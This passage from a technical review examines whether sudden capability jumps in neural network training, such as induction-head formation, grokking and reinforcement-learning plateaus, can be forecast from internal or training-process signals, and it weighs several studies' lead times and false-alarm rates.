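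In the harder language, early behaviour helped check the precursor. If the model shows signs of starting to use repetition, the previous-token head is less likely to have formed for some other purpose. A behavioural test could help a forecaster check an internal signal in the same way, even if the test is poor at predicting the time of a jump on its own.

### Failed forecasts of grokking

Howe developed the scoring rules on 466 grokking runs, which trained models on either modular arithmetic or handwritten digit recognition. Forecasting worked well under familiar conditions. On new seeds, a method that combined several measurements gave a median warning time of 10,400 steps, about 60% of the delay between fitting the training examples and handling unseen ones.

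The same method failed when Howe changed the training procedure. In ordinary runs on the digit task, the overall size of the network's weights is a good predictor of when grokking will occur. When Howe held that size fixed, a forecast based on it gave no advance warning. The combined method also failed, because the change disrupted the measurements that had prevented false alarms. A simpler measure of what the network had learned still gave between 4,400 and 16,400 steps of warning, but was more prone to false alarms.

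Adding a condition based on a known mechanism helped. Howe accepted an alarm only if the size of the weights was in a range that earlier research had linked to grokking, and this version kept a lead of 12,400 steps after the change. Thresholds fitted to the data did not transfer between arithmetic and digits in either direction.

On arithmetic, no method kept false alarms to 5% when the runs included models that had learned the relevant structure but could not generalise. These models showed more signs of progress than successful models did just before their jump. This is a serious problem for any structure test, since a model may learn the structure completely and still lack something else the task requires.

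Another signal, computed from the spectrum of the network's internal states without labelled examples, at first appeared to give 34,200 steps of warning. That would have made it the best forecast in the study, but it failed on fresh runs. Howe concluded that it had mostly detected which runs had received a change in training, rather than which were about to grok.

### How much weight the results can bear

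All the successful forecasts for language models concern induction, whose mechanism researchers had worked out years earlier. The evidence for individual seeds comes from two-layer models and artificial languages. Howe found that the precursor came before induction in all seven cases studied in public models of up to a billion parameters, including two generations of OLMo. Each configuration had only one run, so these cases can't test forecasts for individual seeds. The formula from Aoyama and colleagues covers models of up to about 7 billion parameters, although the largest they trained themselves had 350 million.

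Dong and Howe each worked alone. Both say they fixed their rules before the main tests, and Howe published each plan in a public code repository before running the experiment. This is better than choosing the rule afterwards, but the repository is Howe's own, and no outside body registered the plans. Howe also reports many failed predictions, including the two experiments that broke the original rule, which makes selective reporting less likely. The two sets of results support each other to some extent, since both show that the precursor comes before induction in Pythia and OLMo.

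Howe's method also required dozens of small runs to calibrate the forecast, plus blocked runs to estimate false alarms. A developer training one large model has neither. Howe suggests that developers could create blocked runs at a larger scale by removing the data an ability depends on, but has not tried this.

### Can these forecasts and the no-warning theory both be right?

Lavie and colleagues claim that such jumps give no warning, and Baherwani and colleagues claim that the timing of the jumps depends on chance. Dong presents the ratio as a direct counterexample to both claims, but the forecasts conflict with them less than this suggests.

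The theory from Lavie and colleagues covers only the previous-token head. Even if that head forms without warning, its formation could still be an early sign of induction. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) reports a pattern of this kind in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, a related model. A spectral measure of individual heads rose one or two checkpoints before induction heads formed, but did not rise before previous-token heads formed. The comparison used only ten checkpoints per model, so it could have missed a short lead.

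Howe's thirty runs show the same pattern. The jumps were spread over 1,750 steps, but the time from alarm to jump varied by only 300 steps, so most of the difference between seeds must have arisen before the alarm. Chance largely determined when the previous-token head formed, and induction then followed after a fairly regular interval. A forecaster in this position can give useful notice of induction once the alarm goes off, but can't predict at the start of the run when that will be.

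The disagreement with Baherwani and colleagues arises partly because the studies measured the ability differently. Baherwani and colleagues tested single prompts, on which emergence times were scattered and some small models never succeeded. Dong and Howe measured attention, or average performance on random text, which is much steadier. Dong also used one training run for each model and dataset, which can't show how much timing varies between seeds. Timing varied little between seeds in Howe's runs, but those used two-layer models trained on a language designed to reward induction. Nobody has yet tested whether a precursor can forecast when a particular seed will first solve a particular prompt.

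## Can a test be built before anyone knows the structure?

Induction has a known precursor, but Howe points out that most abilities that would worry a developer do not. Researchers have therefore also looked for signals they can compute for any task, or without choosing a task. Such a signal might show that a model is about to change, but a structure test must also show which abilities the change will affect. Most methods that can identify a shared structure need data from a run in which a model has already learned it.

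### Effective rank and the loss surface

When a model reads 200 examples of a task, its last layer turns each one into a list of numbers. These lists may differ from one another in hundreds of independent ways or in only a few, and effective rank estimates how many. A standard calculation, singular value decomposition, gives the size of the variation in each direction. Dividing each size by the total gives shares *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on. Then

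effective rank = exp(−the sum of *s*ᵢ × ln *s*ᵢ).

Four equal shares give an effective rank of 4, while shares of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give about 1.2.

Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, trained transformers of six sizes, from 405,000 to 151 million parameters, on eight tasks such as copying, sorting and multiplication. Each task had three levels of difficulty, and a task counted as learned once accuracy stayed at 50% or more for three consecutive checkpoints. For every task, the effective rank fell sharply within the first 200 to 1,000 steps and then recovered. The models learned the easy tasks during or soon after this drop, and the hard ones (addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication) mostly well after it.

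Billa compared five signals in the smallest model, using the eight combinations of hard task and difficulty level that it learned:

| Signal | What it measures | Came before the ability |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank of the last layer | Number of directions in which internal states vary | 8 of 8 |
| Largest Hessian eigenvalue | Sharpest curvature of the loss surface | 8 of 8, but very noisy |
| Gradient covariance rank | Variety of parameter updates across batches | 8 of 8, but noisy |
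| Gradient effective rank | Variety of parameter updates across single examples | 3 of 8 |
| Local learning coefficient | How flat the loss surface is around the current parameters | No distinct event |

Billa estimated the local learning coefficient by taking 500 small, partly random steps near the current parameters and measuring the average rise in loss over the last 400. A small rise means the loss surface is flat. The coefficient peaked at about training step 400 and then declined steadily, with no separate change before each ability appeared.

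The perfect scores are weaker evidence than they appear. The smallest model learned its eight hard combinations between steps 1,600 and 16,000, so an alarm set to go off at step 1,000 regardless of any measurement would also have preceded all eight. The scores also leave out two-digit multiplication, the one case that could have revealed a false alarm. The smallest model never learned it, although the collapse occurred on multiplication as on every other task.

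A finer score often gave earlier notice than effective rank. The probability of the right answer reached the midpoint of its total rise 3 to 15 times earlier than accuracy reached 50%. In models with 7 to 85 million parameters, effective rank hit its minimum before that midpoint in a third of the hard cases or fewer. (A live forecast would need a fixed threshold instead of the midpoint.)

Billa is right that effective rank doesn't show when an ability will come relative to others, since the depth of the collapse predicted the order in which models learned the hard tasks no better than chance. Billa also concludes that effective rank shows whether an ability is coming, but the multiplication task that the smallest model never learned is evidence against this.

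### Probes that recover the answer

Billa also trained linear probes to predict each character of the correct answer from the model's last layer. The table shows the smallest model at the last checkpoint before it learned the middle level of each task:

| Task | Whole answers right, model | Answer characters right, probe |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | 0% | 81% |
| Reversing | 2% | 83% |
| Parity | 49% | 87% |
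| Multiplication | 44% | 76% |

Much of the gap arises because the two columns use different units. Answers to the multiplication problems have up to three digits. If a model gets each digit right 76% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all three right 44% of the time, which is what the model scored. In the parity task, the answer is "ODD" or "EVEN". If a probe guesses the first letter and infers the rest from the preceding letters, it averages half an error per 3.5 letters, which gives a score of 86%.

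The copying and reversing tasks give better evidence that the information was there before the model could use it. If the model had copied each digit with the probe's 81% accuracy, it would have gotten all five digits right in 35% of its answers, but it got no answers entirely right. Settling the question for the other tasks would require comparing the probe's accuracy with the model's own accuracy on single characters.

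The comparison doesn't measure lead time either, because it shows only one checkpoint per task, usually 100 steps before the model learned that task. A probe also has to be trained on correct answers. Building one requires no theory of how the model solves a task, but someone must already have chosen the task.

### The results on Pythia

The early collapse also occurred in Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters. Billa measured effective rank on seven sets of prompts, covering abilities such as subject–verb agreement, arithmetic and factual recall, and found that it reached its minimum between steps 32 and 256 on all seven. The lead did not carry over to any of them.

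Billa thinks the larger models find these tasks easy and learn them too early for a gap to appear. To test this, Billa screened seven more benchmarks for a hard one and chose a set of logic puzzles about putting things in order. The 2.8-billion-parameter model solved none of the puzzles up to step 10,000, 24% at step 50,000 and 50% at step 143,000. Its effective rank on them had reached its lowest point at step 32 and recovered by step 1,000, so Billa reports a lead of about 49,000 steps.

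The same collapse at step 32 occurred in the 410-million-parameter model, whose accuracy on the puzzles peaked at 28% and then fell to 4%. An alarm based on the collapse would have been false for that model by the 50% standard. A developer can't use a change that happens on every task in the first fraction of a percent of training to predict which ability to expect. Billa computed the local learning coefficient only for the smallest of the purpose-built models, so these results don't show how it behaves in Pythia.

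### Signals that need no chosen task

Other signals come from the training process itself. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, used the fact that on a curved loss surface the order of two training steps matters. Starting from the same parameters, one takes a step on batch A and then on batch B, goes back, and takes them in the opposite order. The signal is

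defect = distance between the two end points ÷ (length of step A × length of step B).

Xu counted an alarm when the defect exceeded both 20 and ten times its starting level. The two tasks were SCAN, in which a model translates commands such as "jump twice" into actions, and predicting how deeply brackets are nested. The alarm came before grokking in 11 of the 12 SCAN runs that grokked and in all 15 of the bracket runs that did. These counts include only runs that grokked, so they don't measure false alarms.

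For SCAN, Xu fitted the formula

lead = 0.149 × (grokking step)^1.18.

For a run that groks at step 10,000, the formula gives a lead of about 7,800 steps, which puts the alarm near step 2,200. But it also puts the alarm near step 2,200 for a run that groks at step 22,000. For runs that grok after about step 39,000, it gives a lead longer than the time to grokking, which is impossible, and Xu's slowest run took about 115,000 steps to grok. The formula summarises leads measured after grokking and can't be used to forecast when a run will grok.

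The defect seems to have some causal role. Amplifying it made grokking come about 32% sooner on SCAN and 50% sooner on brackets, although it made no difference in earlier experiments on modular arithmetic. A second signal, the share of the parameters' movement that lies along a single direction, was less consistent. It fell before grokking on brackets and modular arithmetic, but after grokking on SCAN.

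*Feature Lottery?* (Yang, 2026) derives a threshold from a model's internal states without using labels. If those states are described as several clusters that start at the same centre, the clusters stay together while they are broad and separate once they are narrow enough. The threshold is the narrowness at which they separate, which equals 1 divided by the largest variance of the states in any direction, so a largest variance of 4 gives 0.25. In a grokking experiment, the model passed this threshold within about 40 steps, and accuracy on unseen examples began to rise more than 8,000 steps later.

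That delay depended on weight decay, a setting that continually shrinks the parameters. None of the three runs without weight decay made the transition. On Yang's account, weight decay affects whether and when a model leaves the plateau, but not the threshold itself, so a model can pass the threshold and stay on the plateau indefinitely. The early signal therefore doesn't predict whether or when the gain will happen.

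### Watching examples move together

Hennick and Corlouer proposed a signal that could also indicate what a model is learning. One of them explains it in a post, *early warning signals for capabilities during training*. If a new ability affects many examples, their losses should begin to fluctuate together before the average loss falls much. The method has four steps:

1. Choose a set of test examples.
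2. Record the loss on each example at regular intervals.
3. Over a sliding window of recent measurements, calculate the covariance between the losses of every pair of examples.
4. Find the eigenvalues of the resulting matrix, which measure the strength of each pattern of joint movement, and calculate their variance.

Suppose the losses on four examples each have a variance of 1. If the losses fluctuate independently, the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix are all 1, so the variance of the eigenvalues is 0. If the losses move in step, the eigenvalues are 4, 0, 0 and 0, and their variance is 3. The test raises an alarm when the variance of the eigenvalues rises sharply.

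The post reports that the alarm worked with almost no tuning on grokking, induction heads, harmful behaviour that emerges during fine-tuning, and the training of simple linear networks. The researchers already knew about all of these transitions. According to Howe, the underlying paper doesn't report lead time or a false-alarm rate, or compare the signal with a baseline such as training loss. The evidence therefore shows that the signal can precede a transition, but not how useful the warning would be. Howe's own label-free signal also looked excellent at first, but then failed on new runs.

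A reader of the post objected that losses could also begin to move together while a model learns a skill gradually, so the alarm may detect learning in general rather than an approaching jump.

The post agrees with Lavie and colleagues that a first-order transition need not produce growing fluctuations. It argues that some sudden transitions in training are still detectable, because the model first has to enter a narrow valley in the loss surface. When it does, the losses of related examples start to move together, before the model has gone far enough along the valley to gain the ability.

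Each eigenvalue comes with a list of the examples that take part in the movement. In principle, a developer could read those examples before the jump and guess what they share. Of these signals, this one comes closest to identifying a structure in advance, but it works only if the test set contains examples that depend on the new ability. The post acknowledges this limit, which is most serious for abilities that nobody has thought to test.

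### Finding structure in a finished run

Liu and colleagues built shared operations into their tasks, whereas Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra looked for the structure in the training data. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, they tracked the loss on individual tokens and grouped tokens whose loss fell at the same time. Because one token may depend on several skills, they also split each change in loss into parts due to the parameters' movement in different directions, and grouped the tokens separately for each direction.

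They tested this on a 9-million-parameter model learning to add three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by ordinary loss recovered the position of each digit in the answer, but not the skill of carrying a 1. Only about half of the tokens in the best group for carrying required it. After they separated the directions, that share rose to 97%. In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, the groups included "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence, and noun phrases that rename the noun before them.

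Researchers could use such groups for the first two steps of the procedure from Lubana and colleagues, finding tasks that improve together and forming a hypothesis about what they share. But they could identify the structure only after the jump. The method takes its directions from checkpoints throughout the run, keeps the directions along which the loss fell between the first checkpoint and the last, and groups tokens by when they improved. Before a jump, the relevant tokens have not improved yet, so they cannot be grouped this way. Once the groups exist, people still have to look at each one and decide what it represents. A structure test based on the result could therefore give a warning only in a later run. Kangaslahti and colleagues also note that the method is hard to apply to larger models because it needs frequent checkpoints and compute-intensive curvature calculations.

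Developers could instead use factor analysis, a standard statistical method, to look for shared structure in benchmark scores. It takes the scores of many models on many benchmarks and finds a few underlying quantities, called factors, that explain why some scores rise and fall together. If every model scores zero on a benchmark, the score doesn't vary and can't be linked to any factor, so the method can connect a factor to an ability only after some models have acquired that ability. A developer could then measure the factor in a new model, but would be assuming, as Zhang and colleagues did with stand-in tasks, that the old correlation still holds.

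### A single run of a large model

General signals apply to any task, which helps a developer with a single large run. Tasks that the model fails to learn, such as the logic puzzles in the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, can partly replace blocked runs like Howe's.

Developers also change their methods from one model to the next. Howe recommends rechecking a warning after any change that could alter the pace of learning. This would take less computation on small models, and Billa suggests that these could serve as a guide to larger runs. When Billa ranked the seven sets of prompts by effective rank, the rankings in the smallest and largest Pythia models had a correlation above 0.92 at 71 of 72 checkpoints. But this correlation doesn't show that abilities appear at the same step in small and large models. In the models Billa trained, three-digit addition appeared between step 6,900 and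 step 13,000, with no steady trend by size, and the largest model was the slowest.

An ability can also fade after it appears. In Howe's measurements, the induction score of the 70-million-parameter Pythia model fell from 0.93 to 0.36 later in training. Evaluators would miss this decline if they stopped testing right after the score jumped.

### Jumps during reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers often train models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and a program checks the answers. A common method, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same problem and makes the better ones more likely. If every attempt fails, none is better than the others, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

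Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, studied a 4-billion-parameter model on programming puzzles in an invented syntax. Before training, the model failed all 128 attempts at every test puzzle. When they rewarded only complete solutions, it made no progress. They then gave partial credit for each test case a program passed. The partial score rose for about 100 steps and levelled off, while fewer than 0.01% of programs passed every test. Finally, they took a model trained with partial credit and rewarded it only for complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

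The partial score would have been an unreliable warning sign. It rose both in the run that solved the puzzles and in the run that never did, and the outcomes differed because of the reward the researchers used next. Counting rare complete solutions may work better, and during reinforcement learning it requires no extra testing. Each step in these experiments included 768 attempts, so a success rate of 0.1% would produce about three successes every four steps.

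*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) offers a theory of these plateaus and jumps. It also describes earlier evidence that real gains come mainly from problems at the limit of a model's current ability. The experiment by Sun and colleagues fits this evidence, since partial credit seems to have brought the puzzles within the model's reach. If the pattern is general, a forecaster would need to know how hard the training problems are as well as the state of the model.

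Zhu, Liu and colleagues looked for a warning in failed attempts at mathematics problems in *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026). They trained a 7-billion-parameter model for ten steps on the same 1,024 problems. At each position in an answer, they calculated how many next tokens the model was effectively choosing between. They divided the average over the first 20% of the answer by the average over the whole answer. For example, averages of 1.8 tokens early on and 1.2 overall give a ratio of 1.5. Failed attempts tended to have higher ratios on problems the model solved soon afterwards than on problems it continued to fail.

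Some of those first successes were probably luck. Zhu and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any of 64 attempts succeeded. A problem with a constant success rate of 1% would meet that standard 47% of the time, so it would often seem to switch between unsolved and solved. In the better of two continuations from the same checkpoint, an average of 120 training problems went from unsolved to solved, and 116 went from solved to unsolved. The ratio may therefore identify problems that the model could already solve occasionally, rather than an ability it was about to acquire.
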